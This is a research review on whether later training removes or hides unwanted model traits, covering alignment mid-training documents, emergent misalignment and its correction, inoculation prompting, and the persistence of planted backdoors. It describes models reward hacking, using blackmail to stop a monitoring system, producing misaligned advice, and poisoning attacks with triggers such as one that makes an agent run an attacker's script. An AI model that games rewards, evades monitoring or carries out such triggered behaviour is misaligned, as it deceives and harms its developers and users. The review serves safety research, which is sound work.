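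Other gains disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Immediately after mid-training, the models trained on constitutional documents behaved more consistently whether or not the prompt said they were being monitored, held to their values better when a user pushed back, and handled conflicts between values better. Cho and her colleagues suggest that documents have a more durable effect on what a model does by default than on its ability to resist pressure within a conversation. Blackmail doesn't fit this division neatly, because the scenario also puts the model under pressure.

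Neither the order of the material nor the inclusion of written-out reasoning made a lasting difference. The study did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not contradict OpenAI's results. It also had no comparison model that learned about the same values in post-training, so it cannot show that mid-training was the better stage for teaching them.

In a much smaller experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage of documents could disappear quickly. Their paper, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, describes an attempt to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents linking compassion to AI assistants and good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated instructions and scored the models' answers to 26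 questions about animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial advantage is partly due to quantity, because the documents supplied 5.1 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only 0.2 million. The later convergence is more informative, although the final scores are hard to interpret. Both models scored higher after 5,000 unrelated examples than after 2,500, so the score must partly measure something other than compassion, perhaps how well the model writes answers.

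Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found a more persistent effect, and suggest that the order of training explains the difference. In the experiment in the table, Brazilek and Tidmarsh added documents to an instruction-tuned model, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. But supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced the effect in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which started from a base model. Scale is another possible reason, since their largest set had 5,400 documents, while the final insertion in *Alignment Pretraining* used about 500 million tokens of stories.

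### Knowing a principle and acting on it

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes how, during work on Gemini 3 Flash, a model learned what its developers wanted but did not act on it. The researchers wrote a list of traits, such as appropriate independence, and trained the model on forum threads, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with those traits. They then fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant showed the traits. The approach follows model spec midtraining, Anthropic's method of training a model on documents that explain the reasons for a developer's rules before fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the behaviour.

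The researchers tested the model's knowledge with general questions, such as which values are important for a language model. The documents improved these answers much more than the conversations did. To test the model's behavior, they used situations unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying different strategies to make Gemini act against a particular trait.

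Early versions trained on documents could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Better documents improved conduct on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from training on conversations. Training on conversations alone improved results on all the tests.

Google DeepMind spent weeks on mid-training without good results, and it often badly damaged the model's general abilities. It helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint instead of one already trained to hold conversations. The best documents also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to apply them. If every example shows a trait in a situation that calls for it, a model can lower its loss by learning to show the trait all the time. The same problem arose in the conversations. After training on many examples of sensible requests for clarification, one version asked for clarification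 even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

This was an informal account of many trials, and the researchers did not test most of the changes one at a time. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used a controlled experiment to measure more directly the gap between what a model says and what it does. The model had to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some documents described AI dispatchers who followed a charter requiring work to be shared fairly, and others described dispatchers who always chose the cheapest crew.

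After mid-training on one kind of document, each model went through instruction tuning and then trained on 8,192 examples of the task. In all of these examples, the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples favored neither rule. In later tests, where the two rules led to different crews, the 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

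Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite rule. The charter model's compliance fell from 90% to 13%, and the other model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Yet in ordinary conversation, the charter model recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making money about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

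Two per cent of the fine-tuning examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents because the other 98% fitted both rules equally well. All the fine-tuning evidence that distinguished between the rules therefore favoured the opposite rule to the documents. The documents set a default that held only when later training favoured neither rule. Real post-training data is rarely so neutral between two rules, and a reward for completing a task could easily favour one of them by accident.

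Reinforcement learning weakened the default even when the task was neutral. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points over a control after training on supervised examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that wrote out their reasoning often used ideas from the charter to narrow the choice of crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

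The researchers also tested whether documents can teach behaviour that post-training leaves out. The documents described all seven clauses of the charter, while the fine-tuning examples showed how to apply only five. For the other two, documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses in general terms, without worked examples. This is a serious limitation, since developers would most like to use documents for situations they cannot demonstrate.

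Most of these conditions had one training run, and the invented task is much simpler than real work. Late documents may still be able to affect an agent's conduct, despite the failures in the dispatch task and in OpenAI's experiment. Reviewing earlier studies, Baines and colleagues report that Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour on unfamiliar agentic tests by training it on documents about its constitution, and that some of the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

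### Endorsing an idea and generalizing from it

Documents might also affect what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Models that learn to cheat like this can become misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, can prevent the spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents with the same message would protect a model in advance, without any change to the later training.

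In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and repair weaknesses, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers.

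The documents had worked by the usual measures. Before reinforcement learning, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating, all more than the original model did.

Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI still became broadly misaligned after they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures into a score, where higher is worse. The measures included deception, cooperation with misuse, and whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without documents or inoculation prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of all four runs scoring above the other five would be one in 126. Inoculation prompts kept the score close to that of models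 that never learned to cheat.

The documents had already made the model somewhat worse before reinforcement learning, mainly in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. That doesn't explain the whole result, because the models trained on documents still ended up worse than the others when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out. Learning to cheat also had its own effect, since a version trained on the documents and then on programming problems without the flaws was less misaligned.

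A further experiment showed that documents can influence what reinforcement learning teaches. Jose and Stastny trained the same original model on 19,000 documents saying that models which cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions appealed to consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

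Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one that pretraining has established. The original model had no strong link between cheating and a particular theory of ethics, but it probably had one between cheating and bad character. Documents that discuss cheating at length may even have strengthened that link while changing the model's stated opinion of it. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of documents also differed in other ways, and all the runs used one model and one set of tasks. The 200 million tokens were also few compared with pretraining, and a larger or more carefully written set might have overcome the older association.

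### Answers, stated beliefs and conduct

Documents added late in training most reliably change a model's answers to questions that resemble the documents. This effect survived conversational post-training in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and a weaker form of it survived reinforcement learning in OpenAI's much more capable model. The documents can also change what a model says about its values, but later training may reverse the model's choices without changing those statements. Effects on conduct are less reliable. The lower blackmail rates in Cho's study are the best evidence here that such effects can last, but that study stopped before reinforcement learning, which weakened or erased the effect in several of the other studies.

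The dispatch task and *Shallow Beliefs* suggest that documents added late in training have the most influence on questions that the rest of training leaves open. They are useful for supplying a default, but are a poor way to correct a trait that pretraining has established or that later rewards encourage. A developer who adds them should therefore test the model's actions after all other training has finished, on tasks that look nothing like the documents. Asking the model about its values is not enough, because the documents may have changed only how it describes them.

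## Benign fine-tuning after misaligned fine-tuning

Developers who find an unwanted trait after fine-tuning can fine-tune the model again on examples of good behaviour, which is a more direct remedy than training it on documents about good behaviour. Researchers have tested this remedy on emergent misalignment, a trait they can produce on purpose with a few thousand training examples.

### Emergent misalignment

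In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that were not about programming.

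*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

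To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active features, drawn here from 2.1 million. One feature that became more active after the bad training responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misalignment. The feature is therefore at least a partial cause of the behaviour.

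When Wang and colleagues amplified the feature in the original model, the loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. This suggests that narrow training can have broad effects because gradient descent can lower the loss on wrong advice by strengthening a character the model learned in pretraining, and that character also behaves badly in other situations. If this is right, training on correct advice should weaken the character, even when the advice is about a different subject.

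### Realignment with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. They then asked 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. After 35 steps with four examples each, the version trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, which was a single ambiguous answer. The version trained on health advice did so 0.5% of the time. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 that misaligned the model.

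Other measurements showed a less complete recovery. The toxic persona feature became less active as the misalignment score fell, but it stayed above normal in the version trained on health advice. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, though some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The version trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct examples from the original field reverse the bad training more effectively, while examples from another field mainly suppress its spread.

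The correction with health advice counts as suppression because one test of the model's internals still detects the trait. The correction with secure code may have done more than suppress the trait, but these tests did not include prompts designed to resemble the insecure-code data.

### Testing with a coding prompt

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) added such prompts. Its title refers to misalignment that appears only when a prompt shares features with the bad training data. The answers can still be bad in ways unrelated to that data.

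The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The users' messages came from a public dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, with and without a system prompt telling it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

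GPT-4o gave fewer misaligned answers as it was trained on more benign examples, both with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 benign examples, it gave almost none without the prompt and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With the prompt, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same prompt.

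With 2,400 answers per condition, these rates correspond to about ten misaligned answers with the prompt and one without. If the prompt made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 85 experiments. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this because a model's answers to the same question are not independent, and in one corrected model most of the misalignment appeared on two of the eight questions.

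The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1, and in a repetition with different benign conversations. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment persisted with the coding prompt even after about 43,000 benign examples. Other cues also elicited misalignment, including a web application template and a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer.

### Mixing good and bad examples

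A developer might hope to dilute bad data with a large amount of good data instead of correcting the model afterwards. Such mixtures often arise by accident, since a few bad examples can easily get into a large training set. Dubiński and colleagues tested dilution by shuffling the insecure code and the benign conversations together in different proportions.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers without coding prompt | Misaligned answers with coding prompt |
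|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Including even a small share of benign conversation in the data made GPT-4o look almost harmless on ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned, and reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data made little difference. GPT-4.1 did worse, with 31.2% of answers misaligned at 20% insecure code and 43.3% at 90%. Some misalignment appeared with the coding prompt even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code.

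Wang and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in GPT-4o when they fine-tuned it on mixtures of secure and insecure code. Its answers to ordinary questions showed mild misalignment only when about 75% of the examples were insecure, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. For health advice, the corresponding figures were 25% and 5%.

In the clearest illustration of conditional misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues generated ordinary recipes for dishes without fish and poisonous recipes for fish and seafood. One recipe for baked cod called for crushed oleander leaves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it pairs of questions, one ordinary and one that referred to fish or the sea.

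The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. It gave none when the user asked how to make a quick buck in general or was bored on a road trip. Neither of the sea-related questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned to associate broadly bad behaviour with the sea, not just to give poisonous fish recipes.

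The recipes made this association easy to learn, because every fish recipe was poisonous and every other recipe was safe. A real dataset would rarely separate good and bad examples so neatly. The misalignment was also less contained in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions when only 10% of its training recipes were poisonous.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes training three smaller models entirely on harmful examples with triggers, to test whether a trigger can confine misalignment without any benign data. Misalignment rates dropped from baselines of 9.5% to 23.5%. This suggests that a distinctive cue in the harmful examples can be enough to make misalignment conditional, even without benign examples for contrast.

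### Why later correction left less than dilution

In the original experiments with insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that resembled the code data, a gap of 45 percentage points. Diluting the data to 20% insecure code brought the rate on ordinary prompts below 0.4% but left a gap of about 22 points. Later correction reduced both the ordinary rate and the gap to less than half a point.

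These figures are only roughly comparable, because the 65% came from a different coding template. But the 22.3% and 0.41% came from the same paper, questions and coding prompt, and the difference between them is too large to be noise.

When training mixes insecure code with benign conversations, the insecure examples keep reinforcing bad behaviour, and the model can fit both kinds of data by learning to behave badly in coding contexts and well elsewhere. If the benign conversations come last, nothing reinforces the bad behaviour any longer, so they only have to weaken it. Ordinary conversation evidently does this even for prompts that look like code.

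In the two-weight model, the correction did not change behaviour on trigger prompts because a separate weight controlled it. In GPT-4o, however, corrective fine-tuning on general conversation removed most of the misalignment that the coding cue triggered, so behaviour with and without the cue must have shared much of its mechanism. The toxic persona feature is a plausible candidate for the shared part.

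However, the two designs also differ in their proportion of insecure code. The model corrected afterwards trained on all 6,000 insecure examples and then on 10,000 benign ones, so 37.5% of its examples were insecure, compared with 20% in the mixture. In mixtures, more insecure code produced more misalignment on average with the coding prompt, so a 37.5% mixture would probably score between 22.3% and 25.0%. Comparing the corrected model with the 20% mixture therefore slightly understates the advantage of later correction.

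The learning-rate schedule could have the opposite effect. The corrected models were fine-tuned in two separate runs, so the benign examples had a new schedule of their own, whereas in a mixture they share one with the bad examples. The total number of updates may also have mattered. A matched experiment would use the same 16,000 examples, the same number of steps and a constant learning rate, and would vary only whether the examples are shuffled or the insecure code comes first.

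If the advantage persisted in that test, it would be an example of path dependence that favours late corrections. GPT-4o had already been trained extensively to behave well before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, and that earlier training did not prevent the misalignment. In these experiments, the most recent training had the greatest influence.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting limited the spread of misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiments. It adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

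This worked on ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could itself become a trigger for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, even harmless prompts, such as one describing the model as a direct, honest assistant, could bring out misaligned answers. The same prompts didn't do this with the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code.

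In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions, in a distinctive format, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked for its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten new models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt.

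When the inoculation instruction was restored, nearly all the answers gave the name. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. In models trained without inoculation, the original inoculation instruction had reduced the rate to zero, so inoculation had created a new trigger, at least with this instruction. Training with a different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona completely when there was no prompt, and only instructions very similar to that one brought it back.

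Less misalignment remained when the training answers came from the model itself. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction. When the test included that instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the eight open-ended questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including written-out reasoning in the training data also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

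These differences may explain why inoculation has looked better in production. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. Those tests left out the inoculation instruction, so they did not measure how strong a trigger that instruction had become.

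### Was the trait removed or hidden?

The argument that 10,000 benign conversations removed nearly all of the misalignment rests on the size of the reduction. The corrected model's misalignment rate of 0.41% is about a sixtieth of the rate in the model trained on 90% insecure code, under the same prompt. The eight questions were also chosen because they tend to bring out misalignment, so the rate in ordinary use could be even lower.

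The argument that benign fine-tuning concealed the misalignment is that what remained became harder to find. With the right cue, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, so a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without the cue, the tester would need about 7,000. Dilution hides a much larger problem, but a tester who uses the cue can find it quickly, because 22.3% of answers are then misaligned and twelve are enough for the same chance.

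The evidence supports both readings for this model. Under the definitions used so far, the trait was suppressed, because a trigger still brought it back, but the correction also made it much weaker when the trigger was present. The model is therefore not equivalent to one that looks equally good on ordinary questions because of dilution.

The small amount of misalignment that remained may also be specific to this experiment. Dubiński and colleagues describe a much larger amount in MacDiarmid's study, where models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training data resembled only the chat-like tests, so a developer who used only those tests would have overestimated the correction.

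Another reason a low misalignment score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of removal is that the score can fall without any change to the weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Gemma 2 9B's misalignment rates ranged from about 17% to 28%, and subtracting a single feature from its activations brought them close to 1%. The misalignment would return once the subtraction stopped, because the weights were the same as before. Further fine-tuning does change the weights, but it could lower the score similarly, by weakening a feature and leaving other effects of the harmful training in place.

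Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Laurène Vaugrante and others in which models rated themselves as more harmful after misaligned fine-tuning and less harmful again after realignment. This is further evidence of a real change, but a model with conditional misalignment might rate itself differently when the cue that triggers it is present.

Changing the learning rate seems unlikely to fix misalignment without better data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate after it had fallen. They looked for runs that had learned the advice equally well or better but were less misaligned elsewhere. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers, as noise would. In most of their experiments, misalignment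 increased as the loss on the bad data fell. They did not add corrective examples, so the result doesn't show whether raising the learning rate again would make a correction more thorough.

Zhang and colleagues also compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from. On two large sets of questions, their scores for individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.30. This weakly supports the idea that misaligned fine-tuning partly undoes a model's earlier safety training and exposes tendencies from pretraining.

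GPT-4o may have needed so few correct examples to realign because it was relearning behaviour that the insecure code had only suppressed. The correction could also have only suppressed the misalignment. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues report a test of relearning savings, which would need a control model trained on the benign conversations but never on the first round of insecure code.

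It would also be useful to repeat the correction with secure code and then test the model with the coding prompt. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that examples from the original field would leave less misalignment, but a developer can choose such examples only after identifying the data that caused the problem.

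## Backdoors under continued clean training

Researchers who tested the corrected GPT-4o had to guess which cues might bring its misalignment back, because nobody had chosen the triggers. A backdoor, by contrast, is a response that someone has deliberately trained a model to give to a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Security researchers worry that attackers could plant backdoors through web pages that developers later collect as training text. Backdoors are also useful for studying corrections, because researchers who plant one know what the model learned and when. They can test for it at any point by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and measuring how often the response appears, which is the backdoor's success rate.

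### Switching from English to German

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint, with the optimizer state restored. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, until nearly every prompt containing it produced German. They then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

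The success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the planted examples had been spread through the earlier text. Souly and colleagues compared three arrangements, all of which had brought the success rate close to 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so ranking them from a single early measurement would have given the wrong order. Because they had only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which arrangement lasts longest.

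In a related experiment, they planted the backdoor 1,000 steps before the end of Pythia's run and trained on clean text for the remainder. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered it by about the same amount. For example, if the first 10 steps lowered it by 15 percentage points and the first 100 by 30, the first 1,000 would lower it by 45. A model that acquired a backdoor halfway through the run would have about 72,000 clean steps left, which is 42 times the 1,700 steps tested but only 1.6 further tenfold increases. The backdoor may fade faster than this extrapolation suggests, because the logarithmic curve comes from the end of the run, when the learning rate was at its lowest.

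Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find for a tester who knew only roughly what the trigger was. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German too, but soon only the exact trigger did.

### Early and late planting

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model learns a backdoor more readily at some stages of pretraining by training checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000-step run on the same planted text. They held the learning rate for all three at its step-142,000 value. Otherwise, the last checkpoint would have received smaller updates than the earlier ones, which is the confound in Liu and colleagues' experiments with code.

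All three checkpoints learned the backdoor after the same few batches, with three random seeds each. This is evidence against a general loss of plasticity, although the backdoor was easy to learn, since the model probably knew some German already and only had to connect it to a phrase. The experiment cannot show whether early backdoors last longer than late ones, because only the backdoor planted at the last checkpoint went through further clean training.

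The order of the training data mattered when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. At a constant learning rate, 20 planted examples had an effect if they came at the start of fine-tuning but not if they came at the end. The clean examples in between must have made the backdoor harder to learn without completely erasing it if the model had already learned it. Souly and colleagues call this path dependence and say they have no good explanation for it. The effect of planting examples early was temporary. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero however many planted examples the model had seen.

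### Why clean text works slowly

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the planted response almost never adds to the loss, and training does not directly remove it. A backdoor stored in its own weights, like the second weight in the two-weight model, would not fade at all under plain gradient descent. The slow decline suggests that backdoors share weights with ordinary language processing, and that clean training disturbs them as a side effect.

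Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this disturbance one step at a time. Let L_b be the loss on the planted response when the trigger is present, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. Let g_b be its gradient and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean step at learning rate η,

L_b(θ − η·g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · (g_b·g_c)

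Liu and colleagues' limit on forgetting contains a similar inner product of gradients. Here a negative product weakens the backdoor, a positive one strengthens it, and gradients at right angles leave it unchanged.

Work on image classifiers supports the idea that the overlap is usually small. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) measured how strongly 20,000 ordinary photographs activated the channels (groups of units) that conventional backdoors use. The photographs activated these channels much less than the channels that ordinary images rely on.

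A backdoor spread over many directions, some with more overlap than others, could produce the logarithmic curve. Suppose it has four equal parts, and clean training halves the first every 10 steps, the second every 100, the third every 1,000 and the fourth every 10,000. The total left is 86% after 10 steps, 61% after 100, 36% after 1,000 and 13% after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in steps removes about 25 percentage points. A backdoor's success rate may not follow its strength so simply, but the example shows how a correction can make quick progress early on and then seem to stall.

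The formula also implies that a higher learning rate should speed up the erosion. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested this with 25 passes of clean fine-tuning on a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in words. At learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. At 10⁻⁴, it worked 33% of the time without weight decay, 69% with a decay setting of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1. These three results don't rise or fall steadily with weight decay, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. Accuracy on clean prompts was 99% or 100% in every case, so a developer could not have used it to identify which models still had the backdoor.

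Training directly against the response works much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the success rate was near zero after 250 steps of eight examples each. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%, though not to zero. The developer needs to know the response to use this method, but not the trigger. The training may also have taught the models to answer in English generally, overriding the link between the trigger and German without removing it. A test of relearning savings could help show whether the link was removed or only overridden, but Souly and colleagues did not report one.

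### Through post-training

Evan Hubinger and others made the persistence of backdoors a prominent question with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As Souly and colleagues describe it, Hubinger's team fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and both survived standard safety training. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, particularly in small models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognize the trigger more exactly instead of removing the response. In the paper's own experiments on agents, later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact.

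Hubinger's team planted their backdoors after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) planted four behaviours during pretraining, in models with 600 million to 7 billion weights, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four persisted, including a backdoor that made models produce gibberish in up to 100% of cases when triggered. The fourth, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, did not persist, and it was the only one that safety training directly opposed. Its trigger still changed the output, which often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn this backdoor properly, in which case safety training had less to remove than it seems.

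Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a longer sequence of stages. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens and turned each into an agent that types commands into a computer. The planted response was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The two triggers were a file path containing a company's name and a string of rare characters. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Each figure is the average of three training runs, rounded to a whole number, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

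| Trigger | Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 14 (0–27) | 15 (0–29) | 13 (1–31) |
| File path | 1.7B | 56 (29–87) | 56 (30–85) | 52 (24–84) |
| File path | 4B | 92 (84–98) | 91 (83–97) | 93 (88–97) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3 (0–7) | 4 (0–8) | 2 (0–4) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 7 (0–16) | 7 (0–17) | 4 (0–9) |
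| Rare string | 4B | 13 (6–23) | 14 (7–24) | 11 (4–20) |

Models without planted text never produced the command. The 4B model's final rate, counting single attempts, was 50.9% with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. These results are for the more persistent of two kinds of planted text. With the other kind, every average in the corresponding table was below 4%, so persistence again depended on how the model had learned the behaviour.

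The last two stages changed little, but they were short. Preference training took about 220 steps at a very low learning rate, and reinforcement learning used about 60 batches of tasks. Supervised fine-tuning was a more demanding test, with roughly 11,000 steps, but its effect is hard to measure because the pretrained models did not yet know the chat format. The three 4B runs with the file-path trigger scored between 1.3% and 85.0% before that stage, and all scored above 83% after it.

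For the same reason, the larger models' advantage could come from learning the backdoor better initially rather than retaining it better, though Hu and colleagues suspect better retention. With three runs per size, the final ranges for the two smaller models overlap, but the 4B model is clearly ahead with the file-path trigger.

Much smaller amounts of planted text usually left little or no backdoor behavior. In single runs with 250 planted documents, the success rate was zero after every stage of post-training. The same number had been enough for a simpler backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Hu and colleagues cite that earlier work as showing that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues tested only a simplified version of post-training, which nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

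Zhan and colleagues started with models that already worked as assistants and planted a backdoor that succeeded 100% of the time, so they could measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on successful software-engineering work, and afterwards trained them with reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

| Model size | Before clean training | After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning | After 150 steps of reinforcement learning |
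|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the changes in the last column amount to one prompt at most. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could also be chance.

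Reinforcement learning can penalize only what a model does during training. On 100 test prompts without the trigger, these models never produced the planted command at any stage of reinforcement learning that Zhan and colleagues checked. If they behaved the same way on the training tasks, there was nothing to penalize. Supervised fine-tuning didn't penalize the command directly either, but it trained the models to imitate the normal next action in situations very similar to those where the trigger had appeared, which may be why it weakened the backdoor so much more.

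### Backdoors and ordinary traits

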